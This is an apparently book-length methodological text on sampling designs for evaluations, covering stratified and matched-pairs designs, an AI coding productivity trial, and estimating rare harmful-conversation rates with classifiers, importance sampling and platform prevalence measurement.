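An evaluator who designs a separate sample for each system can lose the benefit of shared items. Liu and colleagues tested this on the 19 AttributedQA systems, each of which had its own strata because its automatic scores were different. To make the systems share questions anyway, the researchers shuffled the 1,000 questions once per replay. They then filled each system's quota for each stratum with the questions from that stratum that came earliest in the shuffled order.

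With 250 labels per system, the wrong system had the highest estimate in 2.8% of replays under score-based quotas and 0.9% under proportional quotas, even though score-based quotas lowered the MSE for 13 of the 19 systems. The rates were 14.2% and 10.1% with 100 labels per system, and 0.7% and 0.2% with 350.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the comparison with an independent shuffle for each system. The results below are for 250 labels per system.

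| | Shared shuffle | Independent shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong best system, proportional quotas | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Wrong best system, score-based quotas | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| Pairs in the wrong order, proportional quotas | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| Pairs in the wrong order, score-based quotas | 6.8% | 7.7% |

Under proportional quotas, sharing questions between the two systems more than halved the rate of wrong winners without any additional labels. With independent shuffles, score-based quotas ordered the pairs slightly better than proportional quotas, as their lower MSE for most systems would suggest, but with a shared shuffle they did slightly worse.

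The reason is lower covariance between the systems' estimates. Under proportional quotas, every system takes roughly the first quarter of the shuffled list, however its strata are defined, so the systems answer mostly the same questions. Score-based quotas take many questions from some strata and few from others, and the strata differ between systems, so fewer questions overlap and less of the error cancels in the comparison. With the shared shuffle, the average variance of the gap between two systems was about 12% higher under score-based quotas than under proportional ones, and lower covariance accounted for about 80% of the increase.

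Covariance explains much less of the difficulty of choosing a winner, which depends on a few comparisons among the top systems. People judged 71.4% of the answers from the best system, RTR + rerank, to be supported by their evidence. The next two systems scored 65.5% and 63.3%. In the winner's comparisons with those two, lower covariance accounted for only about 9% and 22% of the added variance. The rest came from the individual variances, mainly because score-based quotas had raised the winner's MSE by 51%. Counting the systems whose MSE fell gives all 19 equal weight, but an error in the leader's score affects every comparison that decides first place.

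These results come from one leaderboard, whose best system happened to have badly overconfident automatic scores. Score-based quotas might improve the choice of winner on another leaderboard. The best design also depends on what the evaluator wants to report. The average of learned and score-only quotas put fewer pairs in the wrong order than proportional quotas (6.0% against 6.7%) and picked the right winner slightly more often, but it recovered slightly fewer of the true top three. An evaluator with old, fully labelled results should therefore simulate the actual decision on them, using the planned method of sharing questions, instead of relying on each system's MSE.

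### Items that allow only one test

Language models can often be tested on the same items under two conditions, because a fresh session has no memory of the last one. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compared two conditions on the same 40 financial briefs, which one AI had drafted and another then checked. In one condition, the reviewer was told the true share of drafts with an error, 30%. In the other, it was told 3%. After review, none of the briefs in the first condition still had wrong figures, compared with 22.5% in the second. D and δ are both 0.225, so the formula for shared items gives a standard error of 6.6 points and a 95% interval from about 10 to 35 points. Lijo's interval, calculated by resampling, is the same.

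With human reviewers, each person could have reviewed a given brief only once. When every item receives a single condition, nobody observes dᵢ for any item, and the assignment may by chance give one condition the better items. *Blocking* limits this risk by grouping similar items and randomly assigning the conditions within each group.

Pashley and Miratrix (2020) showed in *Block what you can, except when you shouldn't* that if half the items in every block receive each condition, the gain from blocking depends on how much the blocks differ in the sum of their average outcomes under the two conditions. A difficulty rating is therefore well suited to this design, although it did not help estimate the average gap when both systems answered the same questions.

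The proxy must be available before the assignment. A pre-test score, a forecast or a board's stiffness can be used, but a judge's score for an essay written during the experiment comes too late. Such scores can still help choose which essays people grade, as in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, but even if people graded every essay, the error from the assignment would remain.

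### Matched pairs

The smallest possible block for two conditions is a pair. A matched-pairs experiment has six steps:

1. Measure the proxy on every item.
2. Sort the items by it.
3. Pair neighbours in the sorted list: the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on.
4. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which item receives condition A. The other receives B.
5. Measure the outcomes, and subtract B's outcome from A's in each pair.
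6. Average these differences. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs.

Suppose a laboratory compares two preservatives using 40 boards whose breaking strengths have a standard deviation of 10 megapascals. If it assigns 20 boards to each preservative at random, the standard error of the difference in mean strength is √(10²/20 + 10²/20), or 3.2 megapascals.

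Now suppose it pairs the boards by stiffness. Two boards with almost the same stiffness differ only in the part of their strength that stiffness does not predict, which has variance (1 − ρ²) × 10² for each board. With 20 pairs,

SE = √( 2 × (1 − ρ²) × 10² / 20 )

At ρ = 0.7, as in Teitsma's timber, the standard error falls to 2.3, and the smallest reliably detectable difference falls from about 8.9 to 6.3. Without pairing, the laboratory would have to break about 78 boards to match that precision.

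The analysis also has to account for the pairing. If the laboratory paired the boards but calculated the standard error as if it had not, it would still report about 3.2 and lose most of the benefit.

### When pairing costs precision

Forty unpaired boards give 38 degrees of freedom for estimating the standard error, while 20 pair differences give 19, so pairing raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 2.02 to 2.09. Pairing therefore narrows the interval only if √(1 − ρ²) is below 2.02/2.09. This requires a correlation above about 0.25, though the threshold depends on the size of the experiment.

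| Boards | Multiplier without pairs | Multiplier with pairs | Break-even correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.31 | 2.78 | 0.56 |
| 40 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 1.97 | 1.98 | 0.11 |

Except in very small experiments, the risk of pairing on a proxy is small compared with the possible gain. With 40 boards, a worthless proxy widens the interval by about 3%, and a proxy with ρ = 0.7 narrows it by 26%. Larger blocks reduce the loss from a worthless proxy. Ten blocks of four boards, two treated with each preservative, leave 29 degrees of freedom if the difference between the preservatives is the same for every board. The break-even correlation is then about 0.14, and at ρ = 0.7 the standard error is almost the same as with pairs.

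Blocking can raise the true variance as well as reduce the degrees of freedom. Statisticians had disagreed about whether this was possible, and Pashley and Miratrix traced the disagreement to different assumptions about where the blocks and the items come from. For a fixed set of items, blocking raises the variance when items vary widely within blocks but the blocks have similar averages. The worst pairing of the 40 boards would match strong boards with weak ones so that every pair had the same average. If the preservatives were equally good, the standard error would then be 4.4, compared with 3.2 without pairing. Analyzing the boards as if they were unpaired would understate this error, because the unpaired formula would still give about 3.2.

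Natural pairs can be risky. Two plants in one pot compete for water, so one may do well because the other does badly. Sorting by a proxy is unlikely to create pairs like this. If the proxy is unrelated to strength, the pairs are effectively random, and on average the variance is the same as without pairing. *Insights on Variance Estimation for Blocked and Matched Pairs Designs* (2017) concludes that blocking often but not always improves precision. Pashley and Miratrix encourage researchers to use blocking, but advise against blocking on characteristics that are probably unrelated to the outcome. They also warn that unequal proportions of treated items across blocks can reduce the gain, because some items then count more than others.

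The alternative is to assign items by simple randomisation and adjust for the proxy afterwards with a regression:

outcome = α + β · condition + γ · proxy + error

Here β estimates the difference between the conditions for items with the same proxy score. The regression uses one degree of freedom for the proxy, compared with 19 for pairing. With 40 boards and normally distributed stiffness, adjusting for the proxy starts to help at a correlation of about 0.17. At ρ = 0.7, the standard error of the estimate is about 2.3, the same as with pairing.

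Regression also works when items arrive a few at a time, so the full list can't be sorted in advance. However, it removes most of the predictable variation only if the relation between proxy and outcome is roughly linear, and it corrects imbalances that pairing would have prevented. An evaluator can combine the two methods by blocking on the proxy and then adjusting for any remaining differences within blocks.

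### Splitting a test into parallel forms

Tests of people often need two sets of equally difficult questions, so that someone can take one before a course and the other after it without seeing any question twice. In *Theory of Mental Tests* (1950), Harold Gulliksen described a method for making such sets that he called *matched random subtests*. The test designer plots each question on a chart by its difficulty and its correlation with the total test score, pairs questions that lie close together, and randomly assigns one question from each pair to each set.

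Suppose a test has 40 questions whose pass rates are evenly spaced from 15% to 85%. If the designer splits them at random into two forms of 20, the difference in average pass rate between the forms has a standard deviation of 6.6 points. A person who takes both could seem to improve by that much because the second form happened to be easier. If the designer instead pairs questions of neighbouring difficulty and randomly assigns one from each pair to each form, the standard deviation falls to 0.4 points.

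In practice the pass rates are estimates. If they come from 200 earlier test-takers, their correlation with the true pass rates is about 0.99, and the forms would typically differ by about one point. Estimated pass rates are a much stronger proxy than stiffness is for strength, because they directly measure the property the designer wants to balance. They are less reliable if the earlier test-takers differ from the new ones. The same risk arises when an evaluator uses old models' pass rates to split a benchmark into public and private halves, then tests a new model.

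### Forecasts in a trial of AI coding tools

Human productivity trials have the same problem as the timber laboratory, because a programmer cannot fix the same bug twice. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. Before this assignment, the developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI.

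The forecasts were good proxies for the actual times, with correlations of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, far above the break-even of about 0.10 for an experiment of this size. The researchers planned to use blocks to increase the trial's power, but abandoned blocking after 25 tasks because the developers' task lists were too short. They assigned the rest by simulated coin flip, so they used the forecasts mainly for adjustment afterwards.

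By chance, the tasks with AI were somewhat longer, with an average forecast time without AI of 116 minutes, against 106 minutes for the other tasks. In the raw averages, developers took 34% longer when they could use AI. In the regression that included the forecasts, the slowdown was 19%. Becker and colleagues attributed the gap between the two estimates to the imbalance in task length. Lijo's re-analysis of the same data suggests that this is only part of the explanation, because the two estimates also summarise the times differently.

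| Summary of the slowdown | Without forecasts | Adjusted for forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of average times | 34% | 24% |
| Ratio of geometric means | 23% | 19% |

Long tasks strongly influence the ratio of average times, while the ratio of geometric means is closer to the percentage change on a typical task. Adjusting for the forecasts lowered the estimated slowdown by ten percentage points on one measure and four on the other. The rest of the drop from 34% to 19% came from changing the measure. Blocking on the forecasts would have prevented most of the imbalance, but the researchers would still have had to choose a measure.

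The adjustment narrowed Lijo's interval for the ratio of geometric means by about 12% on a logarithmic scale, less than the 20% that would be expected from a correlation of 0.6. One likely reason is that AI affected some developers more than others, and adjusting for forecasts of task length cannot remove that variation. Even with the adjustment, Lijo puts the smallest reliably detectable effect at about 25%. Detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 tasks, with proportionally more developers.

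Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the trial also doesn't show how often AI helped. Lijo calculates from the data that AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

Developers in this trial deliberately dropped 24 tasks and failed to finish another 13. If the researchers had used matched pairs and analyzed the pair differences, they would also have had to exclude each missing task's partner, which could have removed up to 37 more tasks. A regression keeps every completed task, though either analysis can be biased if the developers' reasons for dropping tasks depend on whether they could use AI.

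Selection became a more serious problem in the next trial. METR (2026) estimated that developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and that new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks that AI probably did speed developers up, and that the true effect could be much larger among the developers and tasks missing from the trial. One participant in the first trial had already said they would probably not join another because they did not want to work without AI on half of their tasks. METR is changing the study's design because pairing and regression can balance only the tasks that enter a trial.

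## Estimating the rate of rare failures

Both outcomes were fairly common in most of the pools so far, but safety evaluations often measure harmful behavior that may occur in one conversation in a thousand or fewer. A random sample then consists almost entirely of harmless conversations, and a proxy score helps little unless the evaluator departs substantially from proportional allocation.

### One harmful conversation in a thousand

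Suppose that 0.1% of a model's conversations are harmful, that a classifier flags 1% of all conversations, and that people can review 10,000 out of many millions. A simple random sample of 10,000 contains ten harmful conversations on average and usually between 4 and 17, so the estimate could easily be 0.04% or 0.17%. The standard error is 0.032 percentage points, about a third of the rate itself. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate would take 100,000 reviews.

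Suppose also that the flagged group contains 80% of the harmful conversations. Then 8% of flagged conversations are harmful, compared with about 0.02% of unflagged ones. Proportional allocation gives the flagged group 100 reviews and lowers the variance by only 6%. The sample still contains about ten harmful conversations, eight flagged and two unflagged. The classifier is a weak proxy in the sense used earlier, because 92% of what it flags is harmless and its flags correlate only 0.25 with harm.

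Neyman allocation is much more precise. The standard deviations are 0.271 in the flagged group and 0.0142 in the unflagged group, so the quotas are 1,616 and 8,384 reviews. The variance is about 3.5 times lower than with a simple random sample of the same size, and the standard error falls to 0.017 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 35,000 reviews to match this.

About 84% of the reviews still go to unflagged conversations, which hold only a fifth of the harm. Dividing the reviews in proportion to the harm, with 8,000 for the flagged group and 2,000 for the rest, would give almost exactly the same variance as a simple random sample, because the extra precision in the flagged group would only make up for the lost precision in the unflagged group. This would happen even though the sample would contain about 640 harmful conversations instead of 131.

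When failures are rare, the standard deviation in a stratum is roughly the square root of its failure rate, so the best sampling rate rises with that square root. A flagged conversation here is about 400 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one, but should be only 19 times as likely to be reviewed.

### The failures the classifier misses

The 8,384 unflagged reviews contain 1.7 harmful conversations on average. Each harmful conversation found there raises the estimate by 0.012 points, 19 times as much as a harmful flagged conversation does, so finding one or two more or fewer matters. The unflagged group accounts for 84% of the remaining variance.

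Knowing more about the flagged group would barely help. If the evaluator knew that group's harm rate exactly and used all 10,000 reviews on unflagged conversations, the standard error would still be 0.014 points. In general, a classifier that misses a share m of the harm can reduce the variance by at most a factor of about 1/m, unless its scores also distinguish among the conversations it does not flag. The limit is 5 for a classifier that catches 80% of the harm and 2 for one that catches half.

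The table keeps the flagged group at 1% of conversations and varies the share of harm that it holds.

| Share of harm flagged | Variance removed by proportional allocation | Variance reduction with Neyman allocation | Reviews of unflagged conversations | Standard error with Neyman allocation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 1.7-fold | 91% | 0.024 |
| 80% | 6% | 3.5-fold | 84% | 0.017 |
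| 90% | 8% | 6.1-fold | 78% | 0.013 |
| 99% | 10% | 27-fold | 51% | 0.006 |

These quotas depend on a guess about how much the classifier misses. Suppose it catches 80% of failures. An evaluator who assumes 99% will review too few unflagged conversations, and the variance reduction will drop from 3.5-fold to 2.5-fold. One who assumes 50% will still get a 3.3-fold reduction. As with other score-based quotas, it is safer to assume that the classifier is worse than it looks.

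If the classifier gives a score and not just a flag, the evaluator can create a middle stratum. Suppose the 4% of conversations just below the flagging threshold hold another 15% of the harm, and the remaining 95% of conversations hold the last 5%. Neyman allocation over the three strata reduces the variance about 6.9-fold, nearly twice the reduction from two strata. The middle stratum gets about a fifth of the reviews.

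### Reviewing only what the classifier flags

A team short of reviewers that reviews only flagged conversations will underestimate the rate of harm, because it misses harmful conversations that the classifier doesn't flag. If it reviewed 10,000 flagged conversations and found that 8% were harmful, multiplying by the flagged share would give a rate of 0.08%, with a 95% interval from 0.075% to 0.085%. This is a precise estimate of the harm that the classifier catches, but the true overall rate of 0.1% is well outside the interval. Reviewing more flagged conversations would narrow the interval without correcting the underestimate.

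Changes in the flagged-only figure over time are also hard to interpret. If users find a new way to obtain harmful answers that the classifier does not recognise, the true rate could double to 0.2% while the figure stays at 0.08%. If engineers improve the classifier so that the flagged 1% of conversations contains 95% of the harm, the figure rises to 0.095% although the model's behaviour has not changed.

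Evaluators face the same temptation in entity resolution, the task of finding records in different databases that refer to the same person or product. Almost all possible pairs of records are non-matches, so evaluators sometimes discard unlikely pairs before sampling. Marchant and Rubinstein (2017), in *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*, warn that this filtering introduces a hidden bias. Some of the discarded pairs are matches, and these are never sampled.

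### When the unflagged sample contains no failures

In the running example, about 18% of Neyman samples contain no harmful unflagged conversations. The usual formula then assigns the unflagged group zero variance. If 8% of the flagged reviews were harmful, it would give an estimate of 0.08% and an interval from 0.067% to 0.093%, which again excludes the true rate. Ordinary intervals have poor coverage when a large stratum appears to have no variation, and this is an extreme case.

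The *rule of three* gives a better answer. If a group's failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in m random reviews is (1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / m ≈ 3 / m

If m reviews find no failures, 3/m is a 95% upper limit on the failure rate, because any higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. With 8,384 clean reviews, the limit is 0.036%, and the true rate in the unflagged group is 0.020%.

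An upper limit for the whole pool must also allow for uncertainty about the flagged group. A cautious method is to calculate a 97.5% upper limit for each group, weight each limit by the group's size, and add them, because the chance that either limit is too low is then at most 5%. If the unflagged sample contains no failures, the limit for that group is 3.7/m, or 0.044%. The limit for the flagged group is about 9.3%, which contributes 0.093 percentage points to the total. The upper limit for all conversations is therefore about 0.14%.

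A sample with no failures can provide little evidence about how good a classifier is. For the classifier in the table that catches 99% of the harm, Neyman allocation gives the unflagged group about 5,130 reviews, and about 95% of such samples contain no failures. The upper limit for the unflagged rate is then 0.058%, although the true rate is 0.001%. If 9.9% of the flagged reviews were harmful, the evaluator could conclude only that the classifier catches at least about 63% of the harm, even before allowing for uncertainty in the flagged rate.

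Ruling out very low rates takes far larger samples than people can usually review. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to about 100,000 conversations that a language model had graded for OpenAI. A failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in that many conversations. To show that a rate is below 0.001%, an evaluator would need about 300,000 reviews without a failure. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see.

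### Earlier work on rare classes

Most methods for this problem come from evaluating classifiers on the web and in databases. *Online Stratified Sampling* (Bennett and Carvalho, 2010) estimates the *precision* of web-scale classifiers, which is the share of accepted items that belong to the class. Its method needed about 20% fewer labels on average to reach the same confidence and interval width. Precision depends only on the items a classifier accepts, so the estimates did not have to account for missed items.

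The details are in a Microsoft patent, Bennett and Carvalho (2013), *Online stratified sampling for classifier evaluation*. The procedure divides items into bins by score, applies Neyman allocation with an optional adjustment for cost, and recalculates the standard error after each batch. One version stops only when the standard error has met its target at least twice in a row, which reduces the risk of stopping on a value that is low by chance.

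*Recall*, the share of all true members of a class that a classifier finds, is much harder to estimate by random sampling. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the approximate variance in a large random sample as

recall × (1 − recall) / (n × share of positives)

In the running example, the classifier's recall is 80% and only 0.1% of the pool is harmful. With 10,000 random reviews, the standard error of the recall is nearly 13 points, and reducing it to 5 points would take 64,000 reviews. The classifier's overall accuracy is easier to estimate precisely, because every reviewed conversation provides information about it.

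Their 2017 method, called OASIS, learns where the rare items are as labels arrive. It creates strata from similarity scores using the Dalenius–Hodges cuts, and typically works well with 30 to 60 of them. The average score in each stratum is the initial guess for its match rate. The algorithm then repeatedly selects a stratum, gets a label for a random pair from it, and updates the guess. Importance weights correct for the unequal chances of selection.

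The theoretically best sampling probabilities can be zero for a stratum currently estimated to have no matches, in which case the algorithm would never sample from it and could not correct a wrong estimate. Marchant and Rubinstein therefore mix these probabilities with uniform sampling, so every pair has some chance of selection. In tests on data with more than 3,000 non-matches per match, OASIS reduced the number of labels needed for the same accuracy by up to 83%. These tests estimated the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, so the saving does not carry over directly to estimating a failure rate.

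### Importance sampling within strata

Adaptive methods need labels to come back a few at a time. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), two researchers at Amazon, study the case where an evaluator has to order all the labels in one batch. They want to estimate the error rate of a classifier already in use, and their method has four steps:

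1. Divide the items into strata by characteristics such as the predicted class or the version of the model.
2. Give each stratum a proportional quota.
3. Within each stratum, draw items with probability proportional to a risk score raised to a power α between 0.25 and 1.
4. Weight each outcome by how much its chance of selection differed from an equal chance, and combine the strata by size.

An exponent of 0.5 gives the square-root rule, which would be the best choice for rare errors if the score were each item's true probability of error. A smaller exponent is safer when the score ranks items well but exaggerates the differences between them.

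The method was tested on six datasets with error rates from 0.44% to 18.9%. The table gives the MSE of simple random sampling divided by that of each method, so higher values are better and 1 means no gain.

| Dataset and error rate | Labels | Strata only | Risk score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Private industrial data, 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
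| Private industrial data, 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Breast cancer, 2.5% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default, 18.9% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The largest gains came where errors were rarest. On MNIST, almost all of the gain came from sampling uncertain predictions more often, and strata based on the predicted digit did nothing useful. On the breast cancer data, the risk score was a poor proxy, and using it alone was slightly worse than random sampling. Adding strata made it better than random sampling. This pool has only 285 items, of which the classifier got seven wrong, so the result may not apply to larger pools.

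The method is not always better than its two components. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that it beats stratification alone exactly when the risk score lowers the size-weighted average variance within strata. A bad score can therefore cancel the benefit of good strata. On a set of handwritten digits with 80 labels, the risk score alone was 3.44 times as efficient as random sampling, and adding strata lowered this to 2.20. On the private data with 2,500 labels, the difference between the two was within the margin of error.

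The researchers also tried several strata and scores on some datasets and highlighted representative combinations. An evaluator has to choose the strata and score before seeing any labels and may not choose as well. When labels can arrive in batches, it may be better to use the earlier batches to decide which items to label next. On MNIST with 1,400 labels, the adaptive method from *Needle in a Haystack* was 12.8 times as efficient as random sampling, compared with 9.3 times for the one-batch method.

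Selecting items with unequal probabilities within strata helped more here than in Yang Liu and colleagues' tests because items in the same stratum still differed a good deal in risk. They differed because most of these strata were not defined by ranges of the risk score.

### Measuring prevalence on a platform

Pinterest, an image-sharing service, uses risk scores to sample content every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which had run for over a year. The system estimates *prevalence*, the share of a day's views that went to content violating a particular policy. User reports cannot provide this figure, because many people do not report the violating content they see and some were looking for it. Across policies, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed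 reports.

Each day's measurement works as follows:

1. Every post that anyone viewed that day gets a weight equal to its number of views times its risk score from the platform's safety models. A small constant keeps every weight above zero.
2. The system draws a random sample in which a post's chance of selection depends on its weight.
3. A language model compares each sampled post with the written policy and labels it as violating or not.
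4. The system divides each post's views by its chance of selection. The estimate is the violating posts' share of the resulting total.

New posts without a risk score receive a typical one, such as the day's median, so they can still be sampled. The scores affect only a post's chance of selection and are never used as labels. One sample can also provide estimates for separate countries or parts of the site, because the system stores how many views each sampled post received in each.

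In three policy areas, using the risk scores raised the share of violating posts in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence confidential. Dobi and colleagues estimate that, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the smallest change they can reliably detect between two weekly averages is 5% to 6.5% of the usual level. Their formula assumes that errors on different days are independent, so they treat this estimate as a best case and check it against past data.

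A sample with more violations can give a less precise estimate. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, sampling in proportion to the risk score raised the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by 46%. Sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the score raised the share to 20%, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score and over 50% wider than when sampling ignored the scores. A few low-scoring violations had such large weights that any one of them dominated the estimate when it was sampled.

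The simulation also included a risk model that became outdated. As the model's scores separated violating and harmless posts less well, the interval widened by up to 63%, but the estimate stayed unbiased. Dobi and colleagues therefore monitor the number of violations in the sample. The effective sample size, the usual measure of how uneven the weights are, hardly changed and would not have shown the problem.

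### False alarms among the harmless

When failures are rare, even a reviewer who seldom makes mistakes can distort the estimated rate. Suppose that reviewers recognise 90% of true failures and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless items as failures. A true rate of 0.1% then produces a measured rate of 0.19%, by the formula given earlier for a judge's error rates. Missed failures can lower the estimate by at most the share missed, here 10%, but the relative error from false alarms grows without limit as failures become rarer.

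Most of the error in the running example would come from the unflagged group. Its 8,384 reviews would produce about eight false alarms and fewer than two true failures, all carrying the same large weight. An expert could recheck every reported failure in this group with about ten extra reviews. Similarly, when its estimate jumps, Pinterest relabels the same sample and sends the most influential violations to experts before accepting the change as real.

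An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for them, but a small false-alarm rate is hard to measure. By the rule of three, showing that it is below 0.01% requires about 30,000 harmless items with no false alarms. These items should come from the same random sample as the estimate, because a convenient test set may be easier to label than the content people view.

### Estimating the rate before release

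A model that nobody has used yet has no real conversations to sample. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) instead have the new model respond in conversations that users had with earlier models. Their estimates predicted later rates of misbehaviour better than baselines built from adversarially selected conversations. Adversarially selected conversations can reveal what a model does under pressure, but estimating how often it will happen requires knowing the probability that each conversation was selected.

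Sheahan and Carroll tried the same approach with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They took a random sample of about 100,000 conversations, had recent OpenAI models write a new final response to each, and used a language model to grade the responses. Because automatic grading is cheap, they did not need a classifier to guide the sampling. They compared the results with rates from about 200,000 or more real conversations per model.

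For three of the models, the predictions were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Across all the models tested, 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Both errors are much larger than the sampling errors in the running example, where even 10,000 random reviews give a standard error of a third of the rate. The predictions were worst for failures linked to tools and longer tasks. These are mostly absent from WildChat, and a larger sample of the same conversations would not have fixed this.
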